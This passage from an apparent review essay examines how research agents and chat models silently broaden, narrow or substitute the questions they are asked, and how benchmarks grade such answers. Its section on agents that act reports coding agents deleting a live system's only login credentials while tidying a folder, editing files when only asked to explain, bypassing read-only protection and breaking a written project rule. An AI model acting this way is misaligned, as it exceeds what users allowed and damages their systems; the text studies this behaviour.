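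The guidance also improved the grading. Han and colleagues compared five model judges with human experts on 45 reports. Dividing the broad dimensions into detailed rubric items did not make the judges agree more with the experts. Adding the guidance raised the average correlation between judges and experts from 0.64 to 0.73, and the share of report pairs they ranked in the same order from 76% to 84%. A judge needs information about what the task called for to recognize surplus material, and a generic rubric doesn't contain it.

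DEER rewards breadth elsewhere, in a dimension called information sufficiency. Three of its four parts count things: claims that are supported or need no outside source, citations that support a claim, and references that support one. The score for a count of *N* is

score = ⌊(*N* − 1)/*D*⌋ + 1, up to a maximum of 10

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and *D* is 15 for claims, 10 for citations and 4 for references. A report with 20 sound claims gets 2 out of 10 for its claims, and a report needs 136 to get full marks. For references, full marks take 37. Nothing in the calculation checks whether a claim bears on the question. The count even includes sentences that only recap an earlier part of the report. A correct one-line answer to the lease question would get 1. The maximum does limit the incentive, since an agent with 136 sound claims gains nothing from the next one.

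*DeepResearch Bench* similarly counts, separately from RACE, how many statements in a report are supported by the web pages they cite. Gemini's agent averaged 111 per report and Perplexity's averaged 31. The count depends only on whether the cited page supports the statement, although Du and colleagues describe it as a measure of "useful and relevant information". Well-sourced statements about the landlord's duties would therefore raise the count just as much as statements about the tenant's.

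Han and colleagues also ran the same models with and without web search, so we can roughly compare how well a report fits the request with the grade it gets. The table gives scores out of 10. Request fulfilment combines how completely the report covers the request, how clearly it states its scope and how useful it is. The overall score averages all seven dimensions, and the last column in each group is for the full research agent.

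| Model | Request fulfilment: no search | With search | Research agent | Overall: no search | With search | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 5.03 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 5.32 | 5.50 | 6.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.96 | – | 4.66 | 5.74 | – | 6.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.08 | 4.57 | 4.51 | 5.67 | 6.41 | 5.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.54 | 5.50 | – | 5.89 | 6.62 | – |

In every comparison, giving the model web access lowered its request-fulfilment score and raised its overall score. GPT-5.2's drop in fulfilment is too small to mean much, but the others are between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Han and colleagues suggest that varied outside information can blur the definition of the problem. The drops would fit an agent that lets its sources decide what the report is about, but they would also fit a different fault, in which the agent spends its effort on searching and leaves out part of what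 the user requested. The overall gain came from the two evidence dimensions, on which a model without search can hardly do well. Readers have good reason to value evidence, but averaging the scores lets it offset a poorer fit to the request.

DEER's "scope" score comes close to measuring whether broadening is silent. It covers whether a report clearly specifies what it includes and excludes, along with its assumptions and limits, and then keeps to them. Research agents scored particularly low on it. Readers often can't tell from the text what these reports are meant to cover, so they are unlikely to notice when the scope has changed. The score isn't a direct measure of silent broadening because it is based on how the report describes its own scope, not on whether that scope matches the question. An agent that answered the lease question with a survey headed "This report covers notice periods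 in residential tenancies" would have stated its scope clearly without telling the tenant that it was wider than the question.

### Length and score

If graders reward breadth, longer reports should tend to score higher. Sharma and colleagues looked for this pattern in three agents from 2025.

| Agent | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 7,519 | 67.7% |
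| OpenAI Deep Research | 6,270 | 66.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1,829 | 56.6% |

The agent with by far the shortest reports also had the lowest score, but three agents are too few to separate the effect of length from other differences between them. Sharma and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation between length and score within each agent's reports. For Gemini and OpenAI, they give it as 0.24 to 0.28 in the main text and 0.20 to 0.28 in an appendix, with a lower figure for Perplexity. At 0.20 to 0.28, differences in length account for between 4% and 8% of the variation in scores. These estimates are uncertain because each agent wrote only 101 reports. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.20 runs from roughly zero to 0.38.

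Sharma and colleagues suggest that thorough reports may naturally satisfy more criteria, or that judges may favour long reports even when checking specific points. They lean towards the first explanation, but note that evaluators have a documented bias towards verbosity. They conclude that only controlled experiments can settle the question.

Correlations within an agent are also hard to interpret. Each agent wrote one report per prompt, so the reports being compared answer different questions and were graded with different rubrics. An agent might both write more and score better on subjects where it can find a lot of information. The study did not compare a short and a long report by the same agent on the same question.

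Even such a comparison would not isolate broadening. In the lease example, an agent could lengthen its answer by quoting an amendment that changes the notice period, which belongs in a correct answer, or by describing the landlord's duties, which doesn't. If the rubric has an item for each, either addition raises both length and score, so the correlation doesn't distinguish between them. A correlation near zero would be just as hard to interpret, since penalties for padding on some tasks could cancel out rewards for broadening on others.

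Sharma and colleagues propose varying a report's length while keeping its information constant, to test whether judges favor wordiness. A test of broadening would instead need to keep the length constant and replace material the user requested with accurate material the user did not request. If a grader gave both versions the same score, it would not be penalizing the change of question.

The wording of criteria can also affect the result. Sharma and colleagues had a language model rewrite their criteria with added qualifiers and examples, then measured how closely a model judge using the new versions agreed with human graders. When the only verdicts were satisfied and unsatisfied, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56 (on a version of F1 that gives each verdict equal weight). Short examples supplied by people had raised agreement slightly. Sharma and colleagues think the model's additions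 shifted the meaning of the criteria, which is a kind of scope drift. This is a reason for caution about methods like RACE, in which a model writes the criteria from the start, but it isn't direct evidence against RACE, which doesn't rewrite human criteria.

### Broadening among recorded failures

Besides scoring reports, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues sorted the faults in about 1,000 reports into 14 categories. Four of these categories relate to broadening. The percentages are shares of all recorded faults, not of reports.

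| Category | Share of failures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to understand requirements | 10.55% | The agent misreads what the user wants, often by matching keywords |
| Content specification deviation | 10.73% | The style, tone or format differs from what the task requires |
| Redundant content piling | 2.51% | The agent fills gaps with redundant material to seem thorough |
| Limited analytical scope | 0.90% | The agent covers only part of a task with many aspects |

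The first category can include scope substitution, but it also covers other failures. In the published example, the user wanted a ranking of the world's top ten research groups in quantum networking. The agent explained in detail how to produce such a ranking but named no groups. As in scope substitution, it answered a different question and left the original one unanswered, but a question about method isn't a wider version of a question about which groups are best. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues don't report how many failures in this category broadened the question and how many changed it in other ways.

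Deviations from the specification overlap with broadening when the user has asked for a particular form of answer. In one case, the user wanted an evaluation of software plugins with a feature matrix, performance benchmarks and a decision framework. The agent wrote something closer to a blog post, with five generic recommendations. Dropping several conditions on the form of the answer made its task easier, but again the main fault was that it delivered less than the user requested.

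The example of redundant content piling, the category that sounds closest to task broadening, shows an agent repeating itself without widening its subject. Its report on AI-generated material in schools presented the same UNESCO and OECD policy guidelines in the methods, results and discussion chapters, with slightly different wording each time. The user had demanded at least 10,000 words. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the agent was filling space because it couldn't carry out the surveys and interviews that the task called for.

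These figures don't show that surplus content is rare. Five language models wrote a failure analysis of each run and then proposed categories, which human experts refined. A grader looking for failures will notice a missing table or an invented statistic, but may see an accurate extra chapter as a strength. Accordingly, the finished list has a category for reports that cover too little of a task but none for reports that cover too much. An annotator would have to file a sound, well-sourced answer to a wider question as a misunderstanding or record no failure.

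## Experiments that vary how precisely a request is worded

Benchmarks with fixed questions can show that an answer was too broad, but not whether the question's wording contributed. Researchers can test this by varying the precision of the request while keeping the task the same. If agents broaden questions mainly because the wording allows a broader reading, precise wording should prevent it, whereas an agent that broadens questions by default should do so however they are worded.

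### Removing details from research questions

The most direct experiment on research agents is *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026). It studied what people leave out in practice by having three junior academics use the agent DR Tulu for their own work for two weeks and reword any question whose answer fell short. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first attempts, 45% lacked a condition on scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer (such as the criteria for a comparison).

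A language model then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked its work. One question is about the benefits and risks of nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. The version without scope leaves out the tonsillectomy. Other versions replace technical terms with generic ones ("a fungus" instead of a named species), drop the user's preferences, or make all these changes at once.

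Three agents answered the questions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. A model judge graded every answer against the complete question, even when the agent had seen only a vaguer one. On ResearchQA, the largest of the three benchmarks, removing all the details lowered average scores by 60–65%. Removing only the scope lowered DR Tulu's average from 79.1% to 61.5%, GPT-5.4's from 61.0% to 46.6%, and Tongyi's from 84.0% to 68.1%. Some questions had no scope condition to remove, so these averages don't compare exactly the same set of questions, but tests on matched questions also found significant drops. On ScholarQA-Bench the drops were smaller, and only Tongyi's was statistically significant.

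The drops in score are evidence that the agents used many of the conditions they were given, because an agent that routinely ignored conditions would write much the same answer without them. When the question mentioned tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote about bleeding after tonsillectomy. Without that word, it wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. It is less clear how strictly the agents kept to the conditions, because the scores measure how much of the expected content an answer covers, not how much extra material it includes.

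The vaguer answers were about as well sourced as the others. When all details were removed from the request, the share of DR Tulu's cited documents that supported its claims went from 50.5% to 50.9%, and GPT-5.4's share went from 70.9% to 68.8%. Neither change was significant.

The study calculates its "query drift" as

drift = 1 − cos(*v*₁, *v*ₘ)

where *v*₁ and *v*ₘ are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, for the agent's first and last searches. Drift is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. The user's question doesn't appear in the formula, so drift can miss broadening as well as exaggerate it. An agent could start and finish with searches on notice law in general, never open the lease, and have almost no drift.

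Drift rose significantly for all three agents only when the researchers removed every detail from the questions. The researchers also classified how each search differed from the previous one. With the vaguest questions, agents less often added a constraint and more often switched to another aspect of the topic. How often they moved to a more general search changed little.

### Asking, stating an assumption, or silently assuming

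Suppose the tenant forgets to attach the lease and asks only how much notice a tenant must give. The agent might ask to see the lease, say that it is assuming a monthly tenancy in England, or give the English rule as if no other could apply. In the last case, the tenant can't tell that the agent made an assumption.

The table shows how often each agent did these things when the researchers had removed all the details. The figures are percentages of answers.

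| Benchmark | Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
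| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

When only the scope was missing, agents almost never asked for clarification (at most 1.7% of the time), and in 57–97% of answers they showed no awareness that it was missing. Not all of these answers were failures. Removing a scope condition often leaves a sensible, wider question, and an agent that answers it has no obvious reason to ask for clarification. Sometimes the condition made no difference. For example, DR Tulu got full marks on a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema whether or not the question specified severity.

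The figures for stated assumptions may also be too high. The classification used the agent's recorded reasoning as well as its answer, so an assumption could count as stated even if it appeared only in the reasoning.

In three of the four kinds of vague question, scores fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they showed no awareness that the question was vague. The researchers suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when the user's meaning is hard to guess. The rubric also gave no credit for disclosing an assumption. When one question no longer named the fungus it asked about, DR Tulu said that it was covering two possible interpretations, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user could still have seen from that answer what had gone wrong and asked again with the species name.

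### Missing facts in legal questions

*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether models notice when a legal question lacks a fact that could change the answer. Its 202 items, annotated by practising attorneys, cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. There are 58 complete questions and 144 versions with something missing. A good model would answer the complete questions directly, and for the incomplete ones it would say what is missing and qualify its answer.

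The main score is F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Recall here is the share of missing facts that the model identifies, and precision is the share of the facts it lists as missing that really are missing. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of language models, uses F2 in a similar test because overlooking a missing fact is worse than listing a few too many. One of its questions concerns a goat that injured two farmhands, but doesn't say which state's law applies or who owns the goat.

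Suppose one model lists ten supposed gaps in the goat question, including both real ones. Its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1. A second model names only the missing state, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Both models have an F2 of 0.56, although the first has an F1 of 0.33 and the second 0.67. F2 is therefore fairly lenient towards models that list many false gaps. Even so, none of the ten frontier models that *InsufficiencyBench* tested had an F2 above 0.46. Median recall was 0.44, so a typical model missed more than half of the absent facts.

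The models either hedged indiscriminately or answered under unstated assumptions they had made up. A model that silently applies California law to the goat has narrowed the question to one state. Hedging across many possible situations may be reasonable if the facts are incomplete, but if they are complete, it broadens a precise question to include possibilities the user has already ruled out. No model handled both complete and incomplete questions well, so completing a legal question does not guarantee a direct answer. The test in *Thomson* can't detect this problem because it has no complete questions.

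*LexPilot* (2026) tested three models on laypeople's questions about Chinese civil cases, where the questions left out essential details. The models told users about the missing details only 4.2–7.3% of the time. They predicted the verdict 34.4–41.3% of the time, which requires assuming the missing facts. Another 19.7–32.0% of the time, they gave generic advice without discussing how those facts mattered. Such advice is close to silent broadening because it moves from the user's case to cases in general, but it was less common than a silent guess about the user's case.

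### Answering only the easier part

Another experiment found models silently narrowing flawed questions. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected more than 15,000 science questions with faults such as false premises, contradictions or missing information. They gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4 and three open models, all now old, in three wordings. The first was the question alone, the second added a sentence inviting the model to say what prevented a valid answer, and the third asked directly whether the question had a problem.

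GPT-4 pointed out the fault in 34.9% of questions presented alone, 48.6% of those with the added sentence, and 88.1% when the prompt asked outright about faults. The open models went from 10–14% to 75–95%. Because every test question was faulty, a model that called everything faulty would score 100%, so the highest figures probably exaggerate how well the models can tell sound questions from faulty ones. Still, the added sentence alone made a large difference, with the scientific question unchanged.

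Ahn and colleagues then read 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model found the fault when asked about it directly, but answered as if nothing were wrong when not asked. In about 35% of the pairs, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered only the part it could solve. One question falsely states that quenching and tempering, two heat treatments for metal, are the same, then asks how enthalpy applies to metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy and ignored the false statement.

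This is silent substitution, but the new question is narrower than the original. An evaluation that looked only for surplus material would miss the substitution. The 25% is a share of GPT-4's failures on faulty questions, so it doesn't show how often current models narrow sound questions.

### Agents that act on a request

Agents that use tools or edit files take extra actions when they read a request more broadly. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families on tasks in eight fields, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. They wrote precise, moderately precise and vague versions of each task, keeping the minimal set of necessary tools the same. Checking a bank balance, for example, needs one tool, so an agent that also fetches the transaction history does more than the task requires.

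All seven models kept almost entirely to the necessary tools when the request was precise. When it was vague, they called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary. Some of that excess comes from the test's strict standard, which counts only the tools needed for the precise version of a request as necessary, though the vague version could reasonably mean more. People who judged a sample of the surplus calls considered 93.3% unwanted for precise requests and 63.9% unwanted for vague ones. They wanted 15.6% of the surplus calls for vague requests and none for precise requests.

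Telling the models to restate the user's intent before acting did not reduce excess tool calls. Telling them to review their planned calls and remove unjustified ones lowered the ratio of calls to necessary tools from 2.28 to 1.74 in a test on moderate and vague requests.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave each coding task two prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent had permission to do. Removing that statement raised the rate of unrequested actions by Anthropic's Claude Code from zero to 17.1%. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes the only copy of the login details for a live system along with the rubbish.

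The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Removing the permission block raised the rate of overstepping by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model that Qu and colleagues compared across products. The product around the model had an even larger effect, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepping in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. The product with the lowest rates asks the user before continuing. Qu and colleagues regard the 0.0% result as a flaw in the test, because an agent can match its actions to the permission block without working out any limits for itself. That result might still satisfy a user who only wants the agent to stay within bounds.

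Explicit wording doesn't always work, though. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a model continue them in the role of the user. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 nevertheless changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the simulated user asked why Kimi K3 had chosen a silent fallback instead of an error, and Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files.

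These results are close to examples of broadening a precise question, because the user asked for an explanation and got new code as well. But a human reviewer checked ten of the model judge's verdicts and disagreed with three, because those edits affected only comments or documentation. If the reviewer had checked all the sessions, they would have upheld an estimated 55% of the cases the judge flagged.

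In another scenario, the agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only. Each of the three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. Lim and Neo then repeated the sessions with a written project rule against editing such files. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra always followed the rule, but Kimi K3 broke it in 13 sessions.

The general grading scale also penalizes silence itself. A substantial expansion gets 5 out of 10 for deviation if the agent discloses it afterwards and 6 if it does not. Silence adds another point when the action could do serious harm. Disclosure doesn't affect a separate score for consequences, since telling the user about a deleted file doesn't restore it. Disclosure helps more with a written answer, because a reader who knows which part is extra can skip it. Graders of research reports could therefore justify a larger gap between silent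 and disclosed expansion than the single point used here.

### Whether the results carry over to precise questions

The high rates of silence on vague requests are weak evidence of how agents treat precise ones, which contain conditions that an agent could drop. The best evidence here on precise requests is the near-perfect compliance in OverAct, which counts against a general tendency to broaden. Claude Code's 0.0% and DR Tulu's different answers with and without the tonsillectomy also count against it. In each case, the agent used a limit the user had stated.

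However, the tasks in OverAct are short. The model chooses from six tools, and many tasks need only one. A research agent runs dozens of searches and writes a long draft, so it has more chances to lose track of a condition. The questions in DeepSearchQA were precise, yet at least 10% of each system's complete answers had extra items. An unnecessary look at someone's medical records is also plainly undesirable, whereas an extra section in a report may raise its grade, so an agent could avoid unnecessary tool calls and still write too much.

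Some benchmark questions are also less precise than they look. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to identify questions that have no single interpretation without further context. The model classified between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in several widely used question-answering datasets this way. The question in the paper's title doesn't specify the championship, the country or the year. An agent that answers it broadly may be interpreting it fairly, even if the answer key accepts only one answer.

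A more direct test would use pairs of questions that differ by one condition, and count the statements in each answer that the condition rules out. For the lease, these would be statements about tenancies in general. If the count were the same with and without "under this lease", the agent would be ignoring those words. If it fell but not to zero, the agent would be applying the condition only in part. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* already includes suitable pairs of questions and answers, so the main remaining step would be to grade the answers for surplus as well as coverage.

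## Tests of whether models keep to a requested limit

Users can limit an answer explicitly, by asking for fifty words or for information from one document only, or implicitly, by asking a question that a single fact would answer. Several tests measure how ordinary chat models handle such limits. These models don't run dozens of searches during which they could lose track of a condition, so their failures are more likely to come from a habit of answering in a certain way.

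### The standards developers set

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave and use it in training. Anthropic says in the preface to *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the document is crucial to training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI admits that its released models do not yet fully follow its *Model Spec* (2025).

OpenAI says its assistant should look beyond the literal wording of a request to what the user meant, but should never pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a peer, for example, the assistant may suggest ways to approach that person but must not message them itself. This limit on goals restricts the assistant's actions much more than its writing.

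If a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. If it can't fulfil an instruction, it should say so before following the rest. This rule comes closest to forbidding silent substitution. An agent that can't find the notice clause in the tenant's lease would have to say so instead of just describing notice law.

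OpenAI is strictest about tasks that involve real-world actions, such as booking a trip. The user and the assistant agree on what the assistant may do, and it must stay within those bounds even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. If a broader scope would substantially improve the result, it should "notify the user and seek approval". The rule concerns actions, but OpenAI's list of side effects to minimize also includes a cost of long answers: "simply generating tokens may technically consume the user's time and money". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model produces.)

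The Model Spec has had a tension between completeness and brevity since its first version. *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2024 version, lists being "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" as a default. The rules above date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rules on scope.

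Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that test 225 of its clauses. In one conversation, a developer has set up a bot that must reply with only a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model complies only if it writes a single haiku, although three would please the user more. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to show how often models exceed the scope of a request. It also leaves out agents that use tools.

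### What a word limit can check

Tests of instruction following often use limits that a program can verify, such as a word count, a required keyword or a bulleted list. The best known is IFEval, a 2023 test with 541 prompts. Grading by program is inexpensive and consistent, but it doesn't check whether the text answers the question.

Suppose the tenant asks how many days' notice the lease requires and adds "in no more than 30 words". An agent replies, "Tenants usually have to give between one and three months' notice, depending on the type of tenancy and local law." The reply has 20 words, so it passes the check, but it answers a question about tenants in general. A reply that gave the correct number and quoted the clause in full might take 45 words and fail.

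A word limit discourages a model from adding material outside the requested scope, but not from substituting it for what was requested. To check whether an answer keeps to a limit such as "under this lease", a grader has to know what the lease contains, or at least recognize a statement that could not have come from it.

### Limits that go against training habits

A model can also pass IFEval because the instructions happen to match what it would have done anyway. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, therefore wrote instructions that conflict with common habits in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning. In their own work on such data, they observed that annotators tend to follow an idealized format, with comments in code and bullet points for advice. They inverted these habits to produce eight types of instruction and 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half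 in English. Models graded the answers, and their verdicts matched those of human experts 98% of the time after the researchers tuned the grading prompts.

Five of the eight types bear on limiting an answer:

- **Code without comments:** the user wants working code with no comments, and sometimes no text outside the code.
- **Unconventional formatting:** the user wants, for example, ten pieces of fitness advice with no list and no paragraph breaks.
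- **Changed instructions:** the user asks several questions about gemstones and gold, withdraws them all, and asks only how many sides a triangle has. A long passage about gemstones follows.
- **Familiar problem, different question:** two people run to the end of a 400-metre path at different speeds, and the user asks how far each of them ran. The speeds are irrelevant, but they invite a calculation.
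- **Only the given text:** the user wants an answer based exclusively on a passage that contains a false statement, such as that H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*.

The table gives scores out of 100 on the English questions for seven of the 22 models.

| Model | No comments | Formatting | Changed instructions | Familiar problem | Only the given text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 82.9 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 70.6 | 82.1 |
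| GPT-5 (high) | 83.7 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 64.9 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6 | 56.6 | 79.6 | 62.3 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 80.1 | 47.5 | 61.1 | 61.9 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 56.2 | 52.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 85.4 | 21.7 | 59.3 | 46.8 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.0 | 30.3 | 50.0 | 39.0 | 61.7 |

Qwen3-235B Instruct was the best model in the table at leaving comments out of code and the worst at avoiding lists and paragraphs. Obeying one kind of limit is therefore poor evidence that a model will obey another. The same model ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. Small differences in the formatting column mean little, since only 41 of the English questions test formatting.

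The last three columns are the most relevant to broadening. In one failure with changed instructions, the user asked for a summary of a passage, then told Claude Opus 4 not to summarize but to repeat another text with three emojis added. The model did both tasks, even though the user had withdrawn the first. A failure on a familiar problem is closer to substitution than to broadening. One physics question stated that a car weighs 1,500 kilograms, added a lot of data about its motion, and asked for the car's weight. Claude Opus 4 set up an equation and answered 91 kilograms.

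The "only the given text" type is the nearest equivalent to "under this lease". A lease may set an unusual notice period, and a model that relies on its general knowledge might give the usual one instead. However, the type is less uniform than its description suggests, since one of its published failures involves adding the letter *b* to the end of every word, which has nothing to do with sources.

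Some verdicts also depend on how broadly the judge reads a limit. When told to "strictly avoid using bullet point format", OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote a numbered list, and the judge counted this as a failure. The user probably wanted no list at all, but the answer arguably followed the instruction as worded.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute these failures to fine-tuning, and the pattern of results is consistent with that. Models that reason before answering generally did better than non-reasoning versions of the same models, perhaps because reasoning gives them a chance to detect that the usual response doesn't fit. But the researchers did not train any models to test the explanation. When they took the best of 32 attempts at each question, four of the five models they tried scored around 90 or higher, which shows that the failures aren't fixed limits on ability.

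### Excess length on simple questions

A user who asks for the capital of Australia rarely adds "and nothing else". Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested this kind of unstated limit with a benchmark called YapBench. It has 304 English prompts for which a very short response is enough:

- 60 unclear inputs, such as "help" or "42", where the model should ask what the user needs or briefly acknowledge the message
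- 126 factual questions, such as who wrote *1984*
- 118 coding requests that one line can satisfy

For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest response that was still correct, clear and sufficient, and they revised or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. If that response has *B* characters and the model's has *L*, then

excess length = max(0, *L* − *B*)

The shortest answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". An answer that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about pressure and impurities has an excess of 146 characters. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three categories, so lower is better. Using medians keeps a few very long answers from dominating the score, but it also hides those answers.

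Borisov and colleagues tested 76 model configurations, counting some models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Overall scores ranged from 22.7 to 1,427 characters. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Overall | Unclear input | Factual question | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 139 | 59 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
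| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

The factual questions are the best guide to broadening. An unclear input has no scope to exceed, though it can lead a model to make one up. For example, Gemini 3 Flash responded to "42" with a survey of the number's role in science, baseball, literature and computing. In the coding category, much of the excess text explains the requested line of code.

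Even on factual questions, a longer answer may contain no extra content. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer than "Jupiter" but adds no information. Median excesses of around 50 characters, like those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could therefore come from answering in full sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median of 196 leaves room for another sentence or two, and GLM-4.5's 986 for several paragraphs. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek-V3.2 named Alexander Fleming but went on to answer a broader question about the drug's history, covering Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's work, wartime production and the 1945 Nobel Prize.

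Newer models were not clearly better or worse. Among the 57 models with known release dates, excess length rose slightly over time, with a correlation of 0.21. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so the trend may be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the best overall score, but several developers had made large improvements. GLM's score improved from 1,427 to 66 between versions 4.5 and 4.7, and Gemini Pro's improved from 540 to 226 between versions 2.5 and 3. Claude Sonnet's score worsened from 200 for version 3.5 to 285 for version 4.5.

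The study included no models from 2026, and developers have adjusted their models since. In March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant gave "richer and better-contextualized results" when searching the web. In May, it said that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant produced fewer overly long responses. Both changes may be improvements, but on a narrow question the first would tend to add material to the answer and the second to cut it.

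YapBench also doesn't check whether answers are correct, because Borisov and colleagues considered the questions trivial for current models. A model that answered "Saturn" to the question about the largest planet would get a perfect score.

### When unrequested context is justified

YapBench counts every extra character against a model, whereas *RESEARCHRUBRICS* gives research agents credit for points the user never requested. Neither approach is always right, as one answer to a YapBench question shows. Asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that scientists define deserts by low precipitation, not heat. Without the explanation, a user who expected the Sahara might have thought the answer was a mistake. The model then listed the three largest deserts, which didn't help the user understand or trust the answer.

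Extra facts also give a model more chances to be wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet and gave its diameter as 4,879 kilometres, but then wrongly added that Pluto, at 2,377 kilometres, is larger.

People who write or grade training data may not see mild broadening as a fault. If annotators learn that good code has comments and good advice has bullet points, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues observed, they have little reason to mark down an answer for an extra accurate sentence. This is an inference from how annotators work, not a measurement of how they judge unrequested facts. A direct test would show them pairs of correct answers, one with an unrequested fact, and ask which is better and whether the longer one has a fault. The test needs both questions because annotators might prefer the longer answer and still think it goes beyond what the user asked.

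The case for adding context is strongest when the addition would change what the user concludes or does. Even then, the model should answer the original question first, so that a reader can stop there, and make clear which part is extra. It could also offer the extra material instead of including it, which would fit OpenAI's rule about seeking approval for a broader scope. But offers can become a nuisance too, and in March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…".

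Disclosure also requires a model to notice that it has gone beyond the question, and models have limited insight into what affects their answers. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the statement would not change their answers, but it changed them in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini. Comparing a finished answer with the question may be easier than predicting an answer in advance, but developers would still need to check whether a model's disclosures are accurate.

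When a user explicitly limits the form of the output, the model has much less room to add to it. A person who asks for a database command can skip any explanation around it, but a program that runs whatever the model returns would try to run the explanation too. If the command would delete something the user probably wants to keep, the model should ask before returning it, because a warning added to the output might break the program or go unread.

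## Audits of legal research tools

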